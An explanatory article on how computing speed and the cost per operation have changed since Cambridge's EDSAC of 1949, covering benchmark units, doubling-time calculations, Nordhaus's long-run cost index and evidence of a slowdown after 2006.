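# Growth in computing speed and the falling cost per instruction since 1949: the doubling trend and its limits

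## What do computing speed, cost per instruction and doubling time mean?

The EDSAC, a computer that ran its first program at the University of Cambridge in May 1949, executed about 650 instructions a second. A desktop processor from 2019 has a speed rating about a billion times as high. Over those seventy years, computing speed grew roughly exponentially while the price of a single operation fell. When people quote different growth rates for the same decades, the difference often comes only from what they count as an operation and what they include in the price.

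### Instructions, clocks and cores

An instruction is one elementary command that a processor carries out. The EDSAC had eighteen, all listed in the University of Cambridge's *Celebrating EDSAC* (2026). One added the number at a given memory location to the accumulator, the register where the machine did its arithmetic. Another stopped the machine and rang a bell. The EDSAC had no instruction for division or for floating-point arithmetic (arithmetic on numbers with a movable decimal point), so programmers had to scale very large and very small quantities by hand.

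The EDSAC was a stored-program computer, meaning that it held its instructions in the same electronic memory as its data. The Whipple Museum's *The EDSAC and Computing in Cambridge* explains that operators of earlier machines had to move switches and parts into place for each new calculation. Nearly all computers since the EDSAC share its basic design, so it makes some sense to compare a count from 1949 with a modern one.

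A processor works in step with a clock, a circuit that emits regular pulses. At a clock rate of 4 gigahertz there are 4 billion pulses, or cycles, each second. Some instructions take several cycles. Modern processors also finish several instructions in one cycle, by working on commands that do not depend on each other at the same time. Most chips now hold several cores, each an independent processing unit. Hence the basic formula:

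instructions per second = clock rate × instructions per cycle × cores

Roth and Martin, in *Performance & Multicycle*, give the simplest case, a single core at 500 megahertz that needs two cycles per instruction and so executes 250 million instructions per second. A four-core chip at 4 gigahertz that completes two instructions per cycle per core reaches 32 billion per second if the work splits evenly among the cores, which it often doesn't.

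### Why the units of speed mislead

Engineers devised MIPS, millions of instructions per second, to compare mainframe computers. But a processor can execute more instructions per second and still get less done. *Performance* (2001), a set of University of Washington lecture slides, gives an example in which two compilers translate the same program for the same machine. The first version executes 100 million instructions in 10 seconds, a rating of 10 MIPS. The second executes 180 million in 15 seconds, so its rating is higher, at 12 MIPS, even though it takes longer to run.

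Instruction counts are even harder to compare between machines of different design. The VAX, a minicomputer of the late 1970s, needed one instruction to add two numbers in memory and store the result. A machine built around an accumulator, like the EDSAC, needs three, and the simplified processors that became popular in the 1980s need four. Word length, the number of bits a processor handles as a unit, also differs. The EDSAC's words had 17 bits and a current desktop's have 64, so one addition today can handle far larger numbers.

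The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, dealt with this partly by borrowing a formula from the roboticist Hans Moravec:

computing power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

The top line is a rough estimate of the information that one operation handles. The bottom line is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication.

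By the 1980s many manufacturers had stopped counting instructions. Instead, they timed a program on the new machine and on a VAX-11/780, which was assumed to run at 1 MIPS, and quoted the ratio. According to the textbook supplement *MIPS, MOPS, and Other FLOPS*, four years passed before Joel Emer of DEC measured the VAX's actual rate and found it was 0.5 MIPS. The convention continued anyway, so later VAXes that ran 3 million instructions a second were rated at 6 MIPS. Modern MIPS ratings are also relative scores, so the desktop's figure is not an instruction count like the EDSAC's 650.

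Calculating a ratio also requires timing a program, and once buyers rely on one program, compiler writers tune for it. Slater (1992), editor of the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report*, complained that this had happened to Dhrystone, then the usual test behind VAX ratings. SPEC, a suite of ten programs, seemed less vulnerable until users found software that made one of them up to ten times faster. SPEC dropped that program from its 1992 suite, and the floating-point score of IBM's top system fell from 160.9 to 93.6 with no change to the hardware.

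A chip's peak speed, which it could reach if every part of it were busy in every cycle, differs from the speed it achieves. Intel announced its i860 in 1989 with a peak of 150 million operations a second. A rival computer built on the R3000 processor had a peak of about 33 million. *MIPS, MOPS, and Other FLOPS* reports that when the first i860 systems became available for testing, the R3000 machine was about 15% faster on the SPEC programs.

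Scientific computing uses FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, which at least counts arithmetic and not commands. The computer scientist Susan Eggers lists the remaining faults in her course notes: machines implement different floating-point operations, the operations take different amounts of time, and the measure covers only programs that use them. How far apart the resulting figures can lie is visible in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives results for the Chinese machine LineShine and the American El Capitan on three tests:

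| Speed in exaflop/s (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Linpack (a large system of equations, in 64-bit arithmetic) | 2.198 | 1.809 |
| Conjugate gradients (much data movement, little arithmetic) | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| Mixed precision (fewer bits per number where possible) | 7.92 | 16.7 |

The supercomputer LineShine has a theoretical peak of 2.736 exaflop/s. It achieves 80% of that on Linpack and less than 1% on conjugate gradients. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that it was still first in November 2026, because the TOP500 ranks computers by their Linpack results. El Capitan is more than twice as fast on mixed precision.

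Most of the sharp drop in speed on conjugate gradients comes from waiting for memory. According to lecture slides from the University of Michigan, which chart processor and memory speeds up to 2010, one memory access takes about as long as 500 arithmetic operations. A program that keeps fetching new data leaves the arithmetic units idle, and a peak rating doesn't account for that idle time.

Some of these differences between measures matter little in a billionfold comparison. Nordhaus linked different tests for different eras into one index, and he checked it by having a 1.7-gigahertz Dell do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. Moravec's formula, applied to those times, made the Dell 470 billion times as powerful as a person with pencil and paper, while the linked index gave 410 billion. The check covers only one machine doing simple sums, but a 15% error is negligible in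 a factor of that size. The hundredfold gap between Linpack and conjugate gradients is large enough to matter. It equals nearly seven doublings, so a growth rate should compare peak speeds with peak speeds, or achieved speeds with achieved speeds.

### What a dollar buys

Price-performance is the number of operations per second that one dollar spent on hardware buys. For example, Nvidia's H100 AI chip has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The research organisation Epoch AI puts its 2025 price at $26,000, so its price-performance is about 38 billion operations per second per dollar.

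In 2023 the same chip cost $30,000, so at sticker prices it became 15% better value in two years. After inflation, however, $30,000 in early 2023 corresponds to roughly $32,000 in late 2025. In constant dollars, meaning prices corrected for inflation to the money of one stated year, the improvement is about 25%. The choice of measure matters much more over a century and a half. Nordhaus found that computation became 7 trillion times cheaper between 1850 and 2006 relative to prices in general, and 73 trillion times cheaper relative to wages.

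Published series also differ in how they handle numerical precision. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses peak speed on 32-bit numbers, while Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits per number so that chips rated at different precisions can be compared. Both count only the purchase price as cost.

The cost per operation has to include the cost of owning and running the machine. For example, a desktop computer might cost $2,000, last five years, run 2,000 hours a year and execute 100 billion instructions a second.

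- Spreading the price over five years gives $400 a year. (Nordhaus charges 10% interest and 10% depreciation a year, which on a new $2,000 machine comes to the same $400.)
- At 200 watts the computer uses 400 kilowatt-hours a year, or $60 at 15 cents each.
- The total of $460, divided by 2,000 hours, is 23 cents an hour.
- In an hour the machine can execute 3.6 × 10¹⁴ instructions, so one dollar pays for about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ of them.

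The cost per instruction depends heavily on hours of use. If the same machine runs day and night, the electricity bill rises to about $263 a year, but the purchase price is spread over 8,760 hours and the hourly cost drops below 8 cents. The cost per instruction falls threefold without any technical progress. The calculation also assumes that the machine always runs at full speed, so it understates the cost per instruction for a computer that spends most of its time waiting for input.

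### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor every year. Two formulas cover most of what one needs:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(annual growth factor)

number of doublings = log₂(total growth factor)

A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. The yearly growth factor is 2 raised to the power of one over the doubling time in years. Doubling every two years therefore means a yearly factor of √2, or about 1.41, which is growth of 41% a year. Growth of 50% a year would multiply a quantity by 2.25 in two years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the recent growth in AI chip performance per dollar in three equivalent ways: a factor of 1.49 a year, a doubling every 1.7 years, and 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

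Nordhaus, like many economists, reports logarithmic growth rates, which are the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor. Something that doubles every year grows at 100% in ordinary terms and 69.3% in logarithmic terms. Logarithmic rates are convenient because a doubling and a halving are the same size, plus and minus 69.3%, while the ordinary figures are plus 100% and minus 50%. The two rates are nearly equal for growth of 2 or 3% a year, but not for growth as fast as that of computers.

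| Doubling time of operations per dollar | Ordinary growth per year | Logarithmic growth per year | Ordinary fall in cost per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 69% | 50% | 1,024-fold |
| 1.5 years | 59% | 46% | 37% | 102-fold |
| 2 years | 41% | 35% | 29% | 32-fold |
| 3 years | 26% | 23% | 21% | 10-fold |

Confusing logarithmic and ordinary rates produces large errors. Nordhaus found that the cost of a computation fell by 64% a year after 1980. That is a logarithmic rate, equivalent to an ordinary fall of 47% a year, which compounds to about 600-fold over a decade. A reader who took the 64% as an ordinary rate would get 27,000-fold. Nordhaus does not use logarithmic rates consistently. He reports that the speed of the top supercomputer grew by 87% a year from 1993 to 2006, which is the ordinary rate calculated from the paper's start and end figures. The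 logarithmic rate is 63%.

### Three trends that often pass for one

Moore's law concerns the number of components on a chip, which Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, expected from 1975 to double every two years. It describes manufacturing and doesn't directly measure how fast a program runs. Designers can use extra transistors to make one core faster or to add more cores, but extra cores don't speed up a program in which each step depends on the one before. The speed of a single processor is therefore a separate trend. Nordhaus estimates that computer performance grew 18% a year faster from 1982 to 2001 than Moore's law would imply, even though he took the law to mean a doubling every eighteen months.

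Operations per dollar is a separate measure that shows how much computation a fixed budget will buy. It can change even when the hardware does not. The H100's gain between 2023 and 2025, for example, came entirely from a lower price. The fastest machine is usually not the cheapest per operation. IBM listed its Blue Horizon supercomputer at $50 million in 2002, or about $30,000 per billion FLOP/s. Nordhaus estimated that this was about 34 times the cost of the same speed in a Dell personal computer two years later.

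## How much faster is a modern desktop than the EDSAC of 1949?

A modern desktop is about a billion times faster than the EDSAC. The EDSAC averaged about 650 instructions a second, while the Ryzen 9 3950X, a desktop processor that AMD released in 2019, is rated at 749,070 MIPS. If the growth is counted in doublings, faster clocks account for 44% of it, more work per clock cycle for 43%, and putting sixteen cores on one chip for the rest.

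### The EDSAC's design

Maurice Wilkes, who had worked on radar during the Second World War, took over Cambridge's Mathematical Laboratory in 1945. Researchers at the university still did long calculations with printed tables and mechanical calculators. Wilkes wanted to give them a faster machine that people other than its builders could use.

EDSAC filled a room five metres by four. It had about 3,000 valves, the vacuum tubes that did the switching before transistors, and drew 12 kilowatts. The University of Cambridge says it ran for 35 hours a week over nine years. One of its earliest real jobs was a differential equation from the geneticist R. A. Fisher, which Wilkes's colleague David Wheeler had solved by April 1950.

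EDSAC's clock ran at 500 kilohertz, or one pulse every 2 microseconds. Most other early designers were aiming for 1 megahertz. Wilkes chose the slower rate because it made the machine easier to build, and he wanted to start experimenting with real programs soon.

The EDSAC's memory stored data as sound waves in mercury. *The EDSAC (1948)*, an internal design report of the laboratory, describes each "tank" as a steel tube about 1.6 metres long. A crystal at one end turned electrical pulses into ultrasonic ones, a crystal at the other end turned them back, and a circuit cleaned them up and sent them round again. A pulse stood for 1 and a missing pulse for 0. The trip took about 1.15 milliseconds, so a tank held 576 pulse positions, enough for 32 words of 17 bits, each with an eighteenth position left blank.

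The speed of sound in mercury depends on temperature. The designers therefore planned to time the clock with another mercury tank at the same temperature, so that the clock and the memory would drift together. In 1949 the EDSAC had 512 words of memory, or about one kilobyte. A second set of tanks doubled this in 1952.

### Where 650 instructions a second comes from

The EDSAC carried out an instruction in two stages. It fetched the instruction from memory, then fetched the number the instruction referred to and did the arithmetic. In both stages, it had to wait for the right word to come out of the mercury delay lines that served as its memory.

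Instructions normally sat in consecutive positions in a tank. By the time the machine had dealt with one, the next had already gone past, so it had to wait for all 32 words to circulate and then for one more. With 18 pulse positions to a word, the University of Cambridge's technical summary gives the maximum speed as:

500,000 ÷ ((32 + 1) × (17 + 1)) = 841 instructions per second

The actual speed was lower because the number needed for the second stage could be anywhere in its tank, and finding it could take up to another full circulation. The average instruction took 1.5 milliseconds, or 667 instructions a second. Cambridge rounds this to 650. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 6th* gives 714 operations a second.

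Some operations took much longer than the average. The EDSAC multiplied by adding a shifted copy of one number for every binary 1 in the other, which took 4.5 milliseconds. Division needed its own short program and took about 200 milliseconds.

### Thirty doublings in seventy years

The Ryzen's 749,070 MIPS is its score on Dhrystone, the test that manufacturers used for VAX ratings. The FPS Review's *AMD Ryzen 9 3950X CPU Review* (2020) found almost the same speed, 755,000 MIPS. Treating the score for now as a count of instructions gives:

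749,070,000,000 ÷ 650 ≈ 1.15 billion ≈ 2³⁰·¹

That is one doubling every 2.3 years, or growth of 35% a year. Doubling exactly every two years would have produced 35 doublings and a factor of 34 billion. Because each doubling took four months longer, the real desktop is 30 times slower than the two-year rule would predict.

If the EDSAC had executed instructions throughout its working life of 35 hours a week for nine years, it would have completed about 38 billion. At its rated speed, the Ryzen executes that many in a twentieth of a second. The EDSAC would have had to run continuously for more than 36 years to execute as many instructions as the Ryzen does in one second.

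The choice of machines makes little difference to the doubling time. Starting from 714 operations a second instead of 650 removes about a seventh of a doubling. Ending with AMD's 64-core Threadripper 3990X of 2020, a workstation chip rated at 2.36 million MIPS, adds 1.7 doublings and brings the average to one doubling every 2.2 years.

Counting one core instead of all sixteen changes the result more. A sixteenth of the Ryzen's rating is about 47,000 MIPS, or 72 million times the EDSAC's speed. That is 26 doublings, one every 2.7 years. The University of Cambridge describes modern computers as "millions of times faster" than the EDSAC, which is fair for a single core but understates the speed of the whole chip.

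### Clock rate, work per cycle and cores

The factor of 1.15 billion splits into clock rate, instructions per cycle and cores:

| | EDSAC | Ryzen 9 3950X | Ratio | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | 500 kilohertz | 4.6 gigahertz | 9,200 | 13.2 |
| Instructions per cycle, per core | 0.0013 | 10.2 | 7,800 | 12.9 |
| Cores | 1 | 16 | 16 | 4.0 |

The clock ratio reflects faster switches and shorter distances. At 4.6 gigahertz, a cycle lasts 0.22 nanoseconds, in which light travels 6.5 centimetres. Light would need about 77 cycles to cross the EDSAC's five-metre room, so a machine of that size could not have kept all its parts in step at the Ryzen's clock rate, even with perfect switches. Most of the gain had come by 2003, when Intel's Pentium 4 ran at 3.2 gigahertz, and clock rates have risen slowly since then. Part of the ratio is due to Wilkes's cautious choice of clock rate,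 since a 1-megahertz EDSAC would have halved it.

The gain in work per cycle is almost as large. The EDSAC needed 769 cycles for an average instruction, partly because it handled numbers one bit at a time. To add two numbers, it fed their lowest bits into the adder together and the next pair one pulse later. A delay circuit held back any carry by one pulse so that it arrived with the next pair. Adding a 17-bit number took 18 cycles, including one for the blank, and reading the instruction out of memory took another 18. The machine spent nearly all of the other 733 cycles waiting for its mercury memory.

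A core of the Ryzen handles all 64 bits of a word at once. It keeps the data it needs most often in a cache, a small fast memory on the chip, and works on several instructions at the same time. The factor of 7,800 breaks down very roughly into 36 for handling whole words instead of single bits, 21 for less waiting and 10 for overlapping instructions.

The split between clock rate and work per cycle is slightly uncertain because the Ryzen's clock rate varies. The review site AnandTech lists a base rate of 3.5 gigahertz and a maximum of 4.7 when only one core is busy. If the chip ran the Dhrystone test at its base rate, the clock ratio would be 7,000 and the work-per-cycle ratio about 10,300, but the overall speedup, which is their product, would be the same.

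### A desktop of 2026, with and without its graphics card

Desktop processors have not changed much since 2024. AMD's top model that year was the Ryzen 9 9950X, also with 16 cores. In April 2026, AMD released a version with more cache but the same number of cores and the same Zen 5 core design (AMD, 2026). The next generation is late. Schräer (2026), in *AMD Zen 6*, reports leaks that the desktop chips will arrive in the summer of 2027, partly because processors for AI and data centres are taking up manufacturing capacity.

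In HotHardware's *Ryzen 9 9950X And 9900X Review*, the 9950X scores 873 billion operations a second on the arithmetic test of SANDRA, a diagnostic program. That is 1.34 billion times the EDSAC's speed, or 30.3 doublings. Over the 77 years from 1949 to 2026, this averages one doubling every 2.5 years.

The 9950X's score of 873 billion is 17% above the 3950X's rating, but this difference doesn't measure growth, because HotHardware reports an overall arithmetic score and not a Dhrystone rating. The difference between the tests affects the long-run average much less. Even if the 9950X's Dhrystone rating were twice 873 billion, that would add only one doubling in 77 years, and the average doubling time would still be close to 2.5 years.

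PC Games Hardware's *Zen 6* discusses rumours that the next generation will have up to 24 cores and clock rates of 6.5 gigahertz, compared with 16 cores and 5.7 gigahertz now. If both are true, they would together multiply peak speed by 1.7, which is less than one doubling in about three years.

Adding a graphics card changes the answer far more. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a high-end desktop card from 2025, has 21,760 small arithmetic units running at about 2.4 gigahertz. Each can do a multiplication and an addition in every cycle:

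21,760 × 2 × 2.41 billion ≈ 105 trillion FLOP/s

This is 120 times the 9950X's score and about 160 billion times the EDSAC's 650 instructions a second. That raises the total to 37 doublings in 76 years, or one every two years.

An operation on the card differs from an average EDSAC instruction, but both machines can multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total in a single operation. The EDSAC could do this about 220 times a second, and the card can do it 52 trillion times a second. That is 240 billion times as fast, which again means speed doubled every two years.

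The card's figure is a peak, though, while the EDSAC's 650 is an average over ordinary instructions. A program gets near the peak only if it does the same arithmetic on many thousands of numbers at once, as graphics and AI models do. Most desktop programs don't, so the factor of a billion is the better estimate for a spreadsheet or a word processor.

### Energy per instruction

Dividing the EDSAC's power by its speed gives the energy it used for each instruction:

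12,000 watts ÷ 650 instructions per second ≈ 18 joules

Lifting a two-litre bottle of water by almost a metre takes about the same energy. Much of the power went into the valves, which need a hot filament to work. The machine's total power comes to 4 watts per valve.

HotHardware lists the Ryzen 9 3950X at 105 watts by default. At 749 billion instructions a second, it uses 0.14 billionths of a joule per instruction, about 130 billion times less than the EDSAC. Energy efficiency has improved by 114 times as much as speed because power fell from 12 kilowatts to 105 watts. Efficiency doubled 37 times in 70 years, or once every 1.9 years.

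This comparison slightly overstates the Ryzen's advantage, because the EDSAC's 12 kilowatts ran a whole computer and the 105 watts cover only a processor. If the complete desktop draws 200 watts, the improvement is about 70 billion-fold. A chip can also draw more power than its rating. The 9950X is rated at 170 watts, but AnandTech's *CPU 2024 Benchmarks* lists a peak of 201. At that power, its SANDRA score implies about 0.23 billionths of a joule per operation, roughly 80 billion times less than the EDSAC used. With any of these corrections, the average doubling time for efficiency stays close to two years.

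### Limits of the comparison

The Ryzen's score of 749,070 MIPS is based on rating the VAX-11/780 at 1 MIPS, but the VAX actually ran at 0.5 MIPS. The Ryzen's speed is therefore only about 375 billion VAX instructions a second, which halves its advantage over the EDSAC. However, one VAX instruction could do the work of three EDSAC instructions. Allowing for both, the increase in speed since the EDSAC is between 29 and 31 doublings.

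Many modern scores come from SANDRA. Techgage's *A Seriously Powerful Sub-$1000 CPU* explains that the program takes the best advantage of whatever chip it runs on, so its results show what is possible and may not match performance in other programs.

The desktop's longer words increase the factor. By Moravec's formula, which accounts for word length and memory size, one operation on a 64-bit desktop with 16 gigabytes of memory is worth nearly three on the EDSAC, which would add about one and a half doublings. The factor is even larger for programs with many divisions, because the Ryzen has a division instruction, while the EDSAC took 200 milliseconds per division.

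Many programs can't make full use of sixteen cores. If a tenth of a program's work must be done in sequence, sixteen cores run it only 6.4 times as fast as one core. The desktop is then about 460 million times as fast as the EDSAC, instead of 1.15 billion times.

Waiting for memory can shrink the factor much further. The EDSAC waited an average of half a circulation, or 0.58 milliseconds, for a word at a random position. HotHardware measured a delay of 66 to 67 nanoseconds between the 9950X and its main memory. The delay has fallen less than 9,000-fold, while the rated speed has risen a billionfold. The EDSAC's average wait was shorter than its average instruction, but the 9950X could do nearly 60,000 operations during one fetch from main memory.

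Caches exist to avoid such delays. The 208 megabytes of cache on AMD's 2026 chip are about 200,000 times the EDSAC's entire memory in 1949. But a program that jumps around in more data than the cache can hold still gains far less than a billionfold in speed.

Two end points also can't show whether progress was steady. If speed had doubled every eighteen months from 1949, it would have doubled thirty times by 1994. It could then have stayed the same until 2019, and the average over the whole period would still be one doubling every 2.3 years.

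## How far and how steadily has the cost of computing fallen?

Between 1945 and 2006, the real cost of a computation halved about every eighteen months on average. It halved every eleven months in the fastest decade, but took more than three years to halve in the slowest. Since the mid-2000s, the cost of computing on ordinary processors has fallen much more slowly, taking at least five years to halve according to the newest figures.

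### One index from pencil and paper to the PC

Most of the long-run numbers come from Nordhaus, who gathered prices and speeds for 253 devices, from the abacus to the supercomputer. In his index, a person who adds two five-digit numbers by hand in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds has a computing power of one. At that speed, a million computations take 278 hours and cost $458 in 2006 dollars. By 2006, a million computations cost about $6 × 10⁻¹¹, roughly seven trillion times less.

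Before the Second World War nearly all commercial machines could only add, so the index uses addition times up to 1944. Where a machine couldn't multiply, Nordhaus assumed repeated addition. He found data on 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered both price and speed reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for early machines can differ threefold. One source is a 1909 booklet from Burroughs, a maker of adding machines, in which a clerk takes nine minutes to add a column by hand and a minute and a half with a Burroughs. Another is a 1946 contest in Tokyo, where a Japanese abacus champion added 50 numbers in 75 seconds on average and the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator took 120.

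For computers built between 1944 and 1972 the index draws on a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, which Nordhaus gives as:

computing power = 10⁶ × (word length − 7) × memory ÷ (calculation time + input-output time)

Unlike Moravec's formula, Knight's includes the time a machine takes to get data in and out. Knight also fitted it to the performance of real machines. According to The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016), Knight's two papers list 225 computers available up to 1963 and another 63 up to 1967. They record cost as the seconds of machine time that a dollar would rent.

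For later machines, the index uses MIPS ratings, Dhrystone and SPEC. The VAX-11/780, which the industry rated at 1 MIPS, links these scores to the older ones. On the index, it has about 150 million times the computing power of a person, so a computer rated at 1,000 MIPS has about 150 billion times that of a person.

Nordhaus calculated costs by adding operating expenses to a yearly charge of 20% of the computer's price, half for interest and half for depreciation, and assuming 2,000 hours of use a year. Computers lose value much faster than 10% a year. With 40% depreciation, the yearly charge would be half the price, and each computation would cost up to two and a half times as much. But costs would rise by about the same proportion for a 1960 machine as for a 2000 one, so the rate of decline would hardly change.

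### The break around 1944

Mechanical calculators brought only modest progress. The best machines before World War II were ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. The typical cost of a million computations fell from $458 by hand to about $92 with the machines of 1900 to 1939.

The trend then broke, most likely in 1944 according to Nordhaus's statistical test, although the data can't clearly separate that year from the years on either side. Engineers were building computers with relays and valves from the mid-1940s, and with transistors from the mid-1950s. On Nordhaus's rates, the cost of computation had already fallen about 6,400-fold in the twenty years before Gordon Moore published his observation about chips in 1965, so Moore's law can't explain that part of the decline.

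No other product has had a comparable fall in price. Relative to wages, the price of electricity fell by 6% a year over the first half-century of electric power, while the price of computing power fell by 47% a year over the six decades after the Second World War. As a result, people used far more computing power. Nordhaus estimates that for every hour worked, the United States had machines with a thousandth of one person's computing power in 1900, about one person's by the middle of the century, and about a trillion people's by 2005.

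### Six uneven decades

Nordhaus estimated a separate rate of decline for each decade from 1945. The rates are logarithmic, and the other columns here follow from them:

| Period | Logarithmic fall per year | Ordinary fall per year | Halving time | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 36% | 1.5 years | 91-fold |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 35% | 1.6 years | 70-fold |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 30% | 1.9 years | 38-fold |
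| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 19% | 3.2 years | 9-fold |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 52% | 0.9 years | 1,700-fold |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 46% | 1.1 years | 800-fold |

A forecaster in 1985 who extrapolated from the previous ten years would have expected the cost of computing to fall ninefold by 1995, but it fell 1,700-fold. A forecaster who did the same in 1975 would have overestimated the next decade's fall by a factor of four.

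The accelerations of 1945 and 1985 stand out from the noise in the data, but the slowdown after 1975 is borderline, and the differences among the first three decades are small enough to be chance. Nordhaus also compared the median machine of each calendar decade with that of the next. The slow period began earlier and was milder by that method, with costs falling 31% a year from the 1960s to the 1970s and 29% a year from the 1970s to the 1980s. He couldn't settle when the slowdown happened or what caused it.

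(The table of medians contains a misprint. It gives the cost of a million computations in the 1950s as $76.40, three times the figure for the 1940s, although the typical machine had become 70 times faster. The growth rates that Nordhaus calculated from the same table fit only 76.4 cents.)

Other researchers have found a similar pattern. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compares several long-run series. One, by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, shows that MIPS per dollar grew more slowly in the 1970s and 1980s, then sped up to a tenfold gain every three and a half years. Their result adds less support than independent data would, because they used a price list compiled by John McCallum that Nordhaus also used for many of his machines.

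The measured rate also depends on which operation is counted. Sandberg and Bostrom found that MIPS per dollar took 5.6 years to grow tenfold and FLOP/s per dollar took 7.7 years. At those rates, MIPS per dollar would grow about 800 times more than FLOP/s per dollar over sixty years.

### Checking the index

An index that links so many different tests could drift over time. Nordhaus timed a Dell whose result came within 15% of its index value, but the test covered only addition and multiplication, and people buy computers for other tasks.

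Nordhaus and a colleague, Eric Weese, therefore compared benchmarks that time whole programs. SYSmark98 used office software such as Word and Excel, and *PC World* magazine ran its own test, WorldBench. On the same 30 machines, released over eleven months in 1998 and 1999, performance per dollar rose by 38% a year on SYSmark98 and by 24% on WorldBench. Because the period is so short, both estimates have a standard error of about 20 percentage points, and the gap between them is weak evidence of a real difference.

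The index does worse in a longer comparison. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar grew by 52% a year on WorldBench and 62% a year on Nordhaus's measure, a gap that compounds to a factor of 2.7 over the ten years. His index may therefore exaggerate progress on everyday PC tasks, though both rates are extremely fast.

Nordhaus argues that the bias over the long run probably goes the other way, because each benchmark contains only tasks that the computers of its day can handle. The SPEC suite of 2000 includes a particle physics simulation that no one would have put in a test in 1966. Many of today's tasks would have been impossible on past machines at any price, so including them would make the measured fall in cost even larger.

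### Why official price indexes fall more slowly

Government statisticians also track computer prices, and their figures fall much more slowly. Nordhaus compared several US indexes with his own, all relative to prices in general:

| Index | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripherals (official) | 1969–2004 | 18.7% |
| Personal computers (official) | 1990–2004 | 28.6% |
| Workstations and personal computers (official producer prices) | 1993–2004 | 31.2% |
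| Computing power (Nordhaus) | 1969–2005 | 50.7% |
| Computing power (Nordhaus) | 1990–2002 | 57.5% |

Over 35 years, a logarithmic fall of 18.7% a year makes computers about 700 times cheaper. A fall of 50.7% makes computation about 50 million times cheaper. (Nordhaus's text gives 23% for the first index, which would mean about 3,000-fold.)

One reason for the gap is how statisticians separate changes in price from changes in quality. They often use hedonic regression, which estimates how much each feature of a product adds to its price. The official US regression for desktop computers included features such as clock speed, memory, disk size and whether the machine had speakers, but no measure of how fast the computer ran programs.

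The other reason is that the price of a computer covers more than processing power. In late 2005 an Intel Pentium 4 processor cost $218, and the Dell desktop built around it cost $809. The remaining $591 paid for the disk, the case, the software and so on. Nordhaus considers this the more important reason, but in his example, removing such extras changes the annual decline only from 45% to 48%. The extras could matter more in an official index, which averages over all the parts. If processing power makes up a quarter of the price and gets 50% cheaper each year, while everything else gets 15% cheaper, the average fall is about 24%.

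Hedonic studies of older machines differ from Nordhaus's estimates just as widely. The Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* cites an index by the economist Robert Gordon in which the quality-adjusted price of mainframes fell 922-fold between 1951 and 1983. Nordhaus's rates imply a fall of about 90,000-fold over the same years. The article points out that cost per operation leaves out storage and input/output, which made up most of the cost of some systems.

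The official indexes are closer to what a buyer of a whole computer gets for the money. Nordhaus's is the better measure of how much arithmetic a budget will buy.

### After 2006

Slower growth is harder to measure. Grace (2017) of AI Impacts explains that even huge errors in single data points can matter little in a long-run chart, because the trend spans ten or fifteen orders of magnitude. Over five years, the same errors can hide all the progress. Grace found conflicting prices and speeds for much of the hardware, and correcting one mistake often revealed others.

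The resulting study, by AI Impacts (2017), looked at graphics processors because they offered the cheapest computation at the time. It used two sets of data:

- Peak speeds and launch prices, mostly from Wikipedia, suggested that the cost of 32-bit arithmetic was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years.
- Passmark, a site that collects benchmark results, publishes a list of the best-value graphics cards. Archived copies of that list showed performance per dollar doubling every 3.7 years, or growing tenfold in 12.

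Over the previous quarter-century, a tenfold gain had taken about four years. Neither dataset showed slowing within the years it covered, so the slowdown must have come earlier or reflected a difference in how people measured. Grace thought the second explanation was possible but unlikely. AI Impacts also warned that its remaining errors were probably biased towards believable results, because the researchers had looked for mistakes mainly when a number seemed wrong.

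Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, appear to disagree. They extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 and concluded that the cost of computation had kept falling rapidly, with the decline slowing only from the mid-2010s. They matched SPEC scores, mostly from high-end servers, to processor prices collected online. SPEC publishes separate scores for whole-number and floating-point arithmetic. For each, a "speed" score measures how quickly a computer finishes one task, and a "rate" score measures how much work it does when running many tasks at once.

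Their annual rates of decline are easy to misread because they use base-10 logarithms. A printed rate of 9.0% a year is an ordinary fall of 19%. Converted to halving times, the results are:

| SPEC score | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, rate | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
| Whole numbers, speed | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | 12.5 years |
| Floating point, rate | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 7.2 years |
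| Floating point, speed | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | cost rose |
| Average decline | 1.5 years | 3.4 years | 21 years |

These figures show a clear slowdown after 2005, when the average halving time more than doubled. From 2005 to 2015 a tenfold fall took about 11 years, which is within the range that AI Impacts found for graphics processors. The two studies report similar rates but describe them differently. AI Impacts called recent progress slow compared with the exceptional pace of the 1990s, while Coyle and Hampton called it rapid compared with the official price index for semiconductors, which fell far less.

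Their claim that the slowdown came only in the mid-2010s fits performance better than cost. On the rate tests, processors kept improving at nearly the old pace until about 2015, but buyers paid more for the faster chips, so the cost per computation fell more slowly. Database Architects' *The Great CPU Stagnation* (2023) describes a similar pattern in the largest server processors, where the number of cores doubled about every three years but the cost per core stopped falling. The date of the slowdown is also uncertain, since the abstract of the journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (2023), puts its start at 2010.

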